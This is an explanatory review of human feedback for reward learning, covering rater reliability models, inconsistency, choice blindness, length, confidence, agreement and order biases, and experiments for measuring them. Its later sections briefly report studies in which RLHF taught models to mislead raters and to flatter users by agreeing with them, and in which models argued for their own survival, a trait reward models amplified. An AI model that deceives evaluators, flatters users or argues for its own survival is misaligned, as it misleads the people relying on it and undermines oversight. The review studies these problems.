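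On real data the gains were small. For the faces, with about 250,000 votes from 4,091 raters, plain Bradley–Terry put 79.0% of pairs in the right order and Shejole and colleagues' method put 79.2%. On a smaller dataset about which of two passages is harder to read, plain Bradley–Terry got 68.0%, their method 69.6% and Crowd-BT 70.0%. The face dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed the gold questions, which may explain why the gain there was so small. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers until these made up 44% of all raters. Plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while the models that estimate each rater's reliability declined far less. Estimating reliability this way seems mainly to protect against very bad raters.

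Estimating β also requires enough votes from each person. When Shejole and colleagues spread 25,000 simulated votes over more and more raters, every method got worse, because it is hard to estimate a person's β from only a few votes.

### Reliability that depends on the question

A nurse may be very good at comparing two answers about drug doses but close to guessing on answers about computer code. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore replace each rater's β with a function whose value can differ for each pair of behaviours. They simulated four raters, each with a β that peaked in one region of the task and decreased with distance from it. They trained simulated robots on the raters' comparisons, choosing the rater for each question either at random or by the highest β.

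Choosing the most expert rater raised the average score over five runs from 259 to 890 for a walking robot, and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart. The pole-balancing scores varied widely between runs, however. Some pairs of behaviours span two areas of expertise, so no rater judges them well. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these pairs by comparing only similar behaviours, but the pole-balancing score then fell to 580. They suggest that the algorithm may learn little from very similar pairs, but with only five runs, the drop could also be due to chance.

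These results show how much it helps to know which raters are good at what, but the researchers set the β functions by hand and let the algorithm choose raters by their true β values. Nobody knows these values for real people, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts to estimate them suggested that doing so would be challenging.

Estimating a separate β for every question runs into the scale problem, because a 95% majority might come from a large gap between the answers or from an easy question. The votes then show which answer is better but not by how much. An estimator needs an extra assumption, for example that a rater's β is the same throughout a topic. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes β depend on the situation the person is acting in, but has only limited preliminary results. Another option is to have an AI judge set β for each comparison.

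### Response time

People tend to answer quickly when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to get more out of each vote, with a version of the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap g, and the person answers once it reaches a threshold a on either side. Cautious people have a high threshold, which makes them slower and more consistent. The model gives

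P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a·g))

average decision time = (a/g)·tanh(a·g)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so β becomes a measure of caution.

Decision time helps most when the choice is nearly certain. With a = 1, people pick the better option 98.2% of the time at a gap of 2 and 99.8% at a gap of 3. It would take hundreds of votes to tell these rates apart, but the average decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. In the paper's experiments, decision times added little for weak preferences but did no harm.

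Decision times can separate β from the gap. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the average vote divided by the average decision time gives g/a. The votes alone give 2a·g, and these two values determine both a and g. However, the model assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's evidence. If one person finds the options harder to tell apart, the method will estimate a smaller gap for that person rather than noisier perception.

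In simulations based on three real-world datasets, adding decision times reduced errors in finding a person's favourite option. The method assumes that a person needs the same amount of time to take in every question, although not knowing this time made little difference in the simulations. Not knowing it might matter much more for chatbot answers, where one pair takes ten seconds to read and another takes five minutes. A rater may also click fast because they didn't read either answer.

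### Agreement between raters

A simpler measure of quality is how often people agree. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three well-known RLHF projects in which raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. We can convert these figures to accuracy by assuming that two people each pick the better answer with probability p and make independent errors. The probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is then p² + (1 − p)². Under these assumptions, 77% agreement corresponds to 87% accuracy, and 63% agreement to 75% accuracy.

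However, swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the formula's result, so an accuracy of 13% also produces 77% agreement. This is a realistic worry when people share a bias. For example, the invented raters from the beginning unknowingly reward length. At β = 3, each of them picks the better, shorter answer only 5% of the time, but any two of them agree 91% of the time, so they would seem highly accurate if judged by agreement alone.

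The joint methods above have the same weakness, because they check raters only against each other. If most raters favour length, the fitted rewards will favour length, and a rater who ignores length will get a low β. In the face dataset, every method got about a fifth of the pairs wrong. Some of those errors probably come from faces that look older than they are to nearly everyone, and no weighting of the raters would correct them. Finding a shared bias requires a standard from outside the group, such as a person's actual age or a reward assigned by the experimenter.

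Low agreement is also ambiguous. Two careful raters with β = 3 agree only 51% of the time when the rewards of two answers differ by 0.1, because the answers are almost equally good. Raters can also disagree because they want different things.

### Choosing which rater to ask

Once an algorithm has a β for each rater, it can use these values to decide whom to ask. The rater with the highest β isn't always the best choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less rational rater can be more informative, because the rater's mistakes reveal how much better one option is than another.

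Suppose an algorithm already knows that A is better than B, and considers reward gaps of 0.5 and 2 equally likely. A rater with β = 10 will pick A more than 99% of the time in either case, so the answer is almost useless for estimating the gap. A rater with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. One vote for B from this rater raises the probability of the smaller gap from 50% to 76%.

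Barnett and colleagues give an algorithm for choosing which rater to ask. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each question, it calculates the expected reduction in the distribution's error from each rater's answer, and asks the rater with the largest. They also prove that, with enough random questions, the algorithm will find the true reward function as long as the raters' β values are positive and finite, which excludes perfect raters.

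One test of the procedure used an invented restaurant guide that had to learn how much people value cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. Each run asked 100 questions, drawing on 21 simulated raters with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 runs, the procedure learned these preferences more accurately than did always asking the most rational rater, always asking one with β = 1, or picking raters at random. It began with highly rational raters, to find out which restaurant in a pair was better, then moved to less rational ones to find out by how much.

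Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed each rater's β was known and constant, and left out systematic biases. Both simplifications matter more here than in most of reward learning. An algorithm can learn which answer is better as long as β is positive, but to learn how much better, it needs the right value of β, because the estimated gap is inversely proportional to it. And if the rater's mistakes come from skimming or from a preference for long answers, the frequency of those mistakes doesn't measure the gap at all.

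Freedman and colleagues extend the idea to an agent that also has to decide when to ask. At every step, the agent either acts, which earns a reward it cannot see, or consults one of several raters. Their main example is a system that recommends research conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The agent plans several steps ahead, weighing what it could learn from a question against the reward it gives up by asking.

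Over 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, this agent earned more than agents that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. That comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the fixed-period agents always consulted the professor with β = 0.01. This professor is right at most 52% of the time with the relevance scores in the paper's example, which run from 1 to 8. The agent also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got a random one.

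Freedman and colleagues point out that the same professor's mistakes could in principle reveal how much more relevant one kind of paper is than another. In practice, telling a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 this way would take about 40,000 answers. The agent's advantage therefore probably came mostly from avoiding the two poor raters and asking only when it needed to.

Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "raters" are COVID-19 tests that differ in accuracy and cost. An algorithm that never ran a test earned slightly more on average, since it paid nothing for testing, but it couldn't find out which vaccine worked best. The method includes a procedure for estimating β from preference data, so β doesn't need to be known in advance. However, it still assumes that raters are noisily rational, share one set of rewards, and differ in judgement only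 in β. An agent that selects raters this way therefore can't detect a systematic bias in its most consistent rater.

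## What systematic errors have been found in people who rate AI outputs?

The simplest way to check a rater is to ask the same question twice. If the answers differ, something other than the quality of the AI's output affected at least one of them. Researchers can do this without knowing the true reward, but it misses errors a rater makes every time, such as always favouring the longer output. To find those errors, researchers check whether judgements change with a feature that shouldn't matter.

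### Raters who contradict themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had scored nearly the same thing twice. In the first, PRISM, people chat with language models and score the replies out of 100. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rate how harmful prompts are, also out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, and found this in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in the harm ratings (36%).

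Both counts include differences that a careful rater should produce. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. A rater who scores a good reply 80 and a bad reply to the same prompt 40 isn't being inconsistent.

The harm ratings cover only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judge that four of these pairs differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records students' grades, and its partner asks more broadly about students' personal details, which should count as more harmful. The paper's breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings came from raters who correctly gave the more harmful prompt a much higher score.

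The other three pairs of prompts make the same request in different words, so they are a better test. For these, 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (17%) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, three pairs of prompts is a very small sample, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

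Most of this inconsistency doesn't favor either wording. When the prompts asked how to reverse-engineer an app, 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, and the average ratings were almost the same, 48 and 49. Only the reactor prompts had clearly different averages, 80 and 65. Either the wording biased raters in one direction, or they thought that "ignoring alarms" described something worse.

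These two datasets contain scores, while most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater who feels generous and adds 15 points to every score still ranks the answers in the same order. Raters also seem to differ less in their comparisons than in their scores, according to earlier work cited in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). The rates of inconsistency in these datasets therefore may not apply to comparisons.

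### Four explanations for a contradiction

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. An answer is called a non-attitude if the person has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic later described constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. That is why people choose differently when a doctor describes the same treatment as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate.

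Ghafouri and colleagues used these ideas to classify 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average.

| Type of response | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
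| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real view that isn't yet firm | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers assigned these types mainly from the content, since they had no access to what the raters were thinking. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. This is plausible, but it makes the strong link between small talk and non-attitudes a product of the method. The sample also contains only contradictions, so the 57% that were non-attitudes doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the classification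 is interpretive.

There is also evidence that many ratings reflect stable views. *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which would be hard to explain if most ratings were arbitrary.

A rater's answers can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could pass any test of whether they repeat their own answers. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, although they might agree completely if the question were clearer.

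### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency pushes judgements in one direction, which would make it more damaging, because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. They also report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

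However, their measure of consistency for this analysis uses all of a rater's scores for one type of harm, such as self-harm, rather than answers to repeated questions. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild self-harm prompts from severe ones can therefore look less consistent than one who gives them all 95. The second rater also has a higher average for these prompts, so the measure itself may create part of the link between consistency and strictness.

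The effect of filtering raters by consistency on verdicts is also hard to interpret. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Removing half the raters at random would be a useful comparison, because a verdict by five people on a borderline prompt can easily change by chance. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

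### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when someone replaces their choice with another, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. People detected only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

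*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, they had to justify their choice on a new page that showed only the answer they had chosen. Four times per person, this page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that falsely labeled it as their choice.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. The other 91% of swaps went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for that figure, which treats the swaps as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger because each person contributed four swaps.

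Wu used language models to sort the written justifications, then checked the results by hand:

- 9% objected that this was not the answer they had chosen.
- 35% gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen.
- 21% gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer.
- 36% were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

One participant chose an answer explaining that the "morning star" is the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

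This shows that people will justify choices they never made, so asking raters to explain their votes is a poor way to check them. But it shows much less about the votes themselves, because a person can have a good reason to prefer answer A and still not notice that the next page shows answer B, especially when the two are no longer side by side. A third of the justifications matched the original choice, which suggests that people often remembered something about it. Some may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

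The 91% is not the share of preference labels that are wrong, because in ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers and the developer records the original click. Testing whether the original choices were stable would require asking people to compare the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work.

Wu also found that participants' original choices matched those in the dataset only 56% of the time, which is more worrying for the labels. Coin flips would have matched 50% of the time. If the participants and the dataset's raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, each group would have picked the better answer about 67% of the time.

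### AI judges in place of people

Since human raters are fallible, a developer might use language models as judges instead. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. After a model chose an answer, Wu asked it why it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false premise in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

The models had an advantage over the human participants because the conversation still contained both answers and their own reasoning. When Wu had the models first state their choice without any reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 52%.

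Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another version, the message correctly named the model's choice but claimed that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which Wu had usable results, the median model switched to the other answer 91% of the time. AI judges thus seem better than people at detecting a false claim about what they chose, but also seem very easy to persuade to change their choice. Normal training pipelines, though, don't include messages that challenge the judge's choice. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are also much weaker than current ones.

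### What happens when labels are wrong at random?

Wu's third experiment trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. The main outcome was the reward margin, the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers on test comparisons. The margin halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for a model with 2 billion.

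Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher, barely changed. In the small model it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. Wu warns that developers who monitor only accuracy could miss the damage.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this pattern. Suppose raters prefer answer A 95% of the time, which implies a reward gap of about 3 at β = 1. If 16% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins about 81% of the recorded votes and the fitted gap falls to 1.4, which still puts A clearly ahead. Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels shrinks the gaps but preserves the order of the answers, much as a lower β would, so stable accuracy is partly to be expected.

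Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the signal in Wu's experiments, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Raters are also most likely to err on these close pairs, where the margin is small. The more labels Wu reversed at random, the more the rewards depended on length. In the small model, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random rater errors can therefore worsen a systematic bias in the reward model.

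Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. The picks were scored by the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures how far the other models departed from that model rather than from what people want.

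None of this measures how many labels in real datasets are wrong. The swaps in the first experiment happened after people had voted, so they can't show whether the error rate in real datasets comes close to 16% or 33%.

### Confident and convincing answers

Raters may mistake a confident tone for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to write texts that varied in assertiveness and complexity. The number of factual errors that people reported depended on how assertive the text was. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers disproportionately more assertive.

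The problem is worst when raters can't check an answer themselves. Training rewards whatever raters approve of, and they may approve of an answer because it is right or because it is convincing. If convincing raters is easier than being right, the model may learn to do that instead. Wen and colleagues, whom Wu cites, found that this can happen in practice (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2025).

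### Length

The best-known bias in preference data is that raters tend to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies that found this in several datasets. The size of the effect varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed comparisons in which preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The effect also seems to depend on the language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, found that people favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, where they did so 86% of the time when judging relevance.

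A small skew in the data can still matter, because training can amplify it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 study in which RLHF greatly increased a slight preference for length.

It is hard to say how much of the preference for longer answers is an error, since a longer answer may contain more of what the person wanted. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of cases. People chose the better output 67% of the time, but this doesn't show whether they were responding to quality or length. The researchers then had 12 of the raters judge some pairs again, with the weaker output now the longer one. They explain that this didn't settle the question either, because the new, longer outputs might have contained more useful analysis.

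Removing the effect of length altogether can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer.

### Agreement and flattery

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with the user. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred was whether it matched the user's beliefs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study that confirmed the pattern across preference datasets.

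Raters show a bias towards agreement when they prefer an agreeable answer to a more truthful one. Preferring agreement is not always a mistake, because users are often right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes recent mathematical work by Shapira and colleagues on how this bias gets into a model. If raters favour agreement, the reward model can learn to score agreeable answers higher, and training then makes the language model more agreeable.

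### Order of presentation

An option's position can influence people without their knowing it. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings. The participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in quality that did not exist.

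Recent measurements of this effect in ratings of AI answers mostly concern AI judges. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. When they compared overall quality with the answers in both possible orders, they chose whichever came first both times in 16% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 5%. These rates may not apply to people, who favoured the last option in the stocking study.

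### Good answers that carry a bias

A reward model can become biased even when every rater chooses correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to answer certain prompts either helpfully and safely but with repeated mentions of the word "AI", or poorly and without it.

The researchers then recruited 20 people online, who each looked at 50 prompts with four answers apiece and picked the best and worst answer to each prompt. In 36% of the 993 usable cases, the answer picked as best mentioned AI and the one picked as worst did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%.

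These raters chose the better answers, which happened to contain the word, and showed no evident preference for the word itself. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, and it preferred the version without the word 79% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. But a comparison records only which answer won, not why, and the reward model trained on these labels scored the version with the word higher in 77% of similar pairs. Using this reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the share containing the word from 20% to 60%, and full reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 100%.

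Hahm and colleagues found similar amplification with models trained to promote brands such as Nike or to argue for their own survival. But picking the best of several answers did not make the word "AI" more common when answers with and without it were about equally good. The researchers had deliberately linked the word to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates such links.

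### Tired and distressed raters

The same person may judge differently after hours of reading disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged strain could make raters favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical advice. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements of raters. Public evidence of such strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label unsafe material, with little from people who compare AI answers.

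The effect of strain would depend on how common it is. Suppose that, at β = 1, rested raters prefer the practical answer by a reward gap of 1 and strained raters prefer the sympathetic one by the same amount. If strained raters cast 20% of the votes, the practical answer still gets 64% of all votes, but the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.6. If they cast 60%, the sympathetic answer wins, and collecting more votes under the same conditions won't change that.

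The proposed pilot study would compare how three successive versions of Tulu 3, a public language model, respond to distressed users and to neutral questions. It could show whether the planned measures of sympathetic style work. But showing that strain affects raters would require an experiment, or records of what each rater had seen before voting, which companies rarely publish.

### Which errors could a single β represent?

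| Error | Effect on votes | Can a single β represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Moves votes towards 50% | Roughly |
| Order effect, with the order randomised | Moves votes slightly towards 50% | Roughly |
| Non-attitudes | Turns votes on some questions into coin flips | Only if those questions get their own β |
| Bias towards length, confidence or agreement | Makes one kind of answer look better than it is | No |
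| Lasting strain | Makes sympathetic answers look better than they are | No |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Makes raters pursue different rewards | No |
| A bias linked to quality | None, since raters choose correctly | Yes, but the learned reward can still be biased |

Order effects show that the same error can be systematic or nearly random, depending on how the developer collects the data. As *DIAL* (2026) points out, statisticians have long been able to add the order of presentation to the Bradley–Terry model. One way to write this is

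P(A over B) = σ(β·g + δ)

when A comes first, with −δ in place of δ when A comes second. As before, g is the reward gap and σ the logistic curve, while δ is the advantage of coming first. If g = 1, β = 1 and δ = 0.5, raters choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. With a random order, the average is 72%, almost the same as the 73% expected without any order effect. If A always came first, the fitted gap would be 1.5 instead of 1.

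The same applies to the wording of the question. If every rater sees the same version, its influence becomes part of the learned reward. Showing each rater a randomly chosen version makes the effects of wording partly cancel out.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models could handle these problems, for instance by giving each rater and each question its own parameters. They agree that such models exist, but argue that developers should treat the four types of response differently, by discarding non-attitudes, collecting constructed preferences more carefully, fixing the task that produces artifacts, and training on genuine preferences. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissive judgements.

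The second argument is weaker because it relies on their doubtful measure of consistency, and because a model can include a tendency to favor one direction just as it can include an order effect. The first is stronger because ordinary preference data often can't show which type of response a vote is. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A. Everyone might slightly prefer A, or a fifth of them might firmly prefer it while the rest guess. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, however many raters there are. If the same people voted again, they would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, and it would take about 300 repeated votes to tell the two cases apart reliably.

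## How can an experiment with people measure a bias?

A researcher can identify errors only by comparing answers with a standard for the right answer. Ordinary preference data contains no such standard, so it can't show how much of raters' preference for longer answers is a mistake. An experimenter can supply a standard by assigning a reward, asking questions with provable answers, asking the same thing in two ways, or comparing a quick judgement with a better-informed one.

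### Assigning a reward

Economists give participants a reason to want an otherwise worthless item by promising them money for it. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called this induced value. Because the experimenter sets the amount, they know how much the item is worth to each participant. If a participant pays $2.50 for a token worth $2, the experimenter can record the 50-cent loss as the size of the error. In another paper, Smith compares a participant without such a promise to an investor who buys shares but has no claim on the company's earnings.

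Participants' pay has to depend on what they do in the experiment. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, call a payment "salient" if it varies with the results of a participant's actions, so a fixed fee for taking part isn't salient.

The set-up used to fit β can also expose a bias that everyone shares. For example, an experimenter could pay people to pick the summary with more correct facts while varying the length of both summaries. If people keep picking the longer one when it has fewer correct facts, length is misleading them, even if they all agree. But an assigned reward gives people a goal, so the experiment can't show whether they misjudge what they themselves want, or whether they want anything in particular. People who misunderstood the payment rule will also look biased, so the experimenter needs to test whether participants understood it.

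### Questions with provable answers

Some choices have a right answer for anyone who prefers more money to less. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, give this pair of gambles as an example:

| Prize | Chance in gamble A | Chance in gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 5% | 10% |
| $14 | 5% | 0% |
| $90 | 0% | 5% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

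A offers at least as good a chance as B of winning any given amount or more. For instance, the chance of winning $14 or more is 95% with A and 90% with B. Economists say that A stochastically dominates B, and no attitude to risk can justify choosing B.

People sometimes choose dominated gambles. In the laboratory data that Thomas and colleagues examined, the better gamble usually got between 84% and 100% of the choices. In a large online dataset, the range was 62% to 97%.

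This test doesn't require teaching participants a reward, but it only works when one gamble dominates the other, which is true of just 16% of the problems in the online dataset. The equivalent for AI answers would be two answers that are identical except that one contains a wrong sum. Researchers could use such pairs to measure how often raters miss a mistake, but not whether raters give too much weight to a friendly tone, because nobody can prove how much weight tone should get relative to accuracy.

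### Asking the same thing in two ways

An experimenter who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether a person's answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues match different checks to different problems. Repeating an item in a later session can reveal a non-attitude, rewording it can reveal a constructed preference, and reordering the options can reveal a rater who settles for the first acceptable one. They also mention preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale.

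A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. These checks also miss raters who consistently misread a criterion such as "helpful". To find these raters, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods such as asking several questions about the same criterion and comparing how groups of raters answer.

### Giving people more time or information

The experimenter can also treat a person's better-informed judgement as the standard. If a rater prefers one of two pieces of code, then runs both and switches, the original vote was probably a mistake. This method can catch errors due to haste or ignorance, but not a bias that survives reflection, and the new information may be misleading.

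In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested how information about a system affects judgements of its behaviour. They randomly assigned 259 people to watch a self-driving car drive well, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with each pair showing a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route.

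After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers also analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. This filter is risky because the videos may have changed people's confidence as well as their preferences.

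This evidence doesn't show that either group was biased. Whether a car should drive fast depends on how likely it is to crash, so both groups may have answered sensibly given what they believed about the car. A better-informed judgement is a useful standard only if the information is representative. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing raters unfiltered examples of how the system currently behaves.

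### An example: judging a delivery van

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people a reward and then tested how they used it. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short driving segments, most three moves long.

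The usual model in reward learning adds up the rewards within each segment. If R₁ and R₂ are the two sums, it predicts

P(1 over 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ is the logistic curve, as before. Knox and colleagues proposed that people look instead at how far a segment falls short of the best possible play, which they call its regret. Without chance events, this gives

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

P(1 over 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

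Here V is the most reward that the van could still collect from a given position. Suppose every move has a reward of −1 and two vans each start five moves from the destination. One drives two moves towards it and the other drives two moves away. Both segments have a reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The prize for arriving cancels, so we can leave it out. V(start) is then −5 for both vans, while V(end) is −3 for the van that approaches the destination and −7 for the other. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the van that approaches.

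Knowing the reward function completely isn't enough to decide which choices are errors. Knox and colleagues describe two driving segments. In one, a car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment has more reward, but the second has less regret, so preferring the second is a mistake if people should choose by reward and correct if they should choose by regret. An experimenter who assumed the usual model, in which people choose by reward, would record this preference as a bias, even though the person may only be anticipating the crash.

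To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They dropped 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers. Excluding people for their sheep answers makes the data cleaner, but it also removes some of the errors that a study of bias should count.

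The researchers fitted one scaling factor per model, which serves as β, and tested each model on answers they had left out of the fitting. The average penalty (the negative log-probability of the answer) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the usual model and 0.57 for the regret model. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer people gave. The regret model did better, but most of the variation in people's answers remained unexplained. Neither model could explain all of it, because the penalty for a vote of "same" is at least 0.69 whatever the prediction.

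Knox and colleagues also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This is an efficient way to tell models apart, though it probably exaggerates how much the choice of model matters for ordinary pairs.

They then used each model to learn a reward function from the answers and tested the resulting driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually did slightly better.

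The usual model did this well only after the researchers collected a second round of data. With the first round, it produced driving that was worse than random, because both segments in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the van reached an end point. Adding $2 to the reward for every move then raises both sums equally and leaves the predicted votes unchanged, but it turns a cost of $1 per move into a gain of $1, so the best plan is to drive around forever. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because a change in the best plan changes the regrets. The second round included segments that ended early, to give the usual model a fairer test.

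The advantage of the regret model may be much smaller for chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, shows that the two models make identical predictions when both segments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt arguably meet these conditions.

### From answers to a human model

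A model with more parameters can always fit the existing answers at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a good fit isn't evidence of a bias. The experimenter should fit several rival models, including one without the bias, and compare their predictions for people and tasks left entirely out of the fitting. This tests whether a model has captured more than the habits of a few participants or the quirks of one set of questions. Knox and colleagues' held-out answers all concerned the same town and the same rewards, so they can't show whether the result would hold in a different task.

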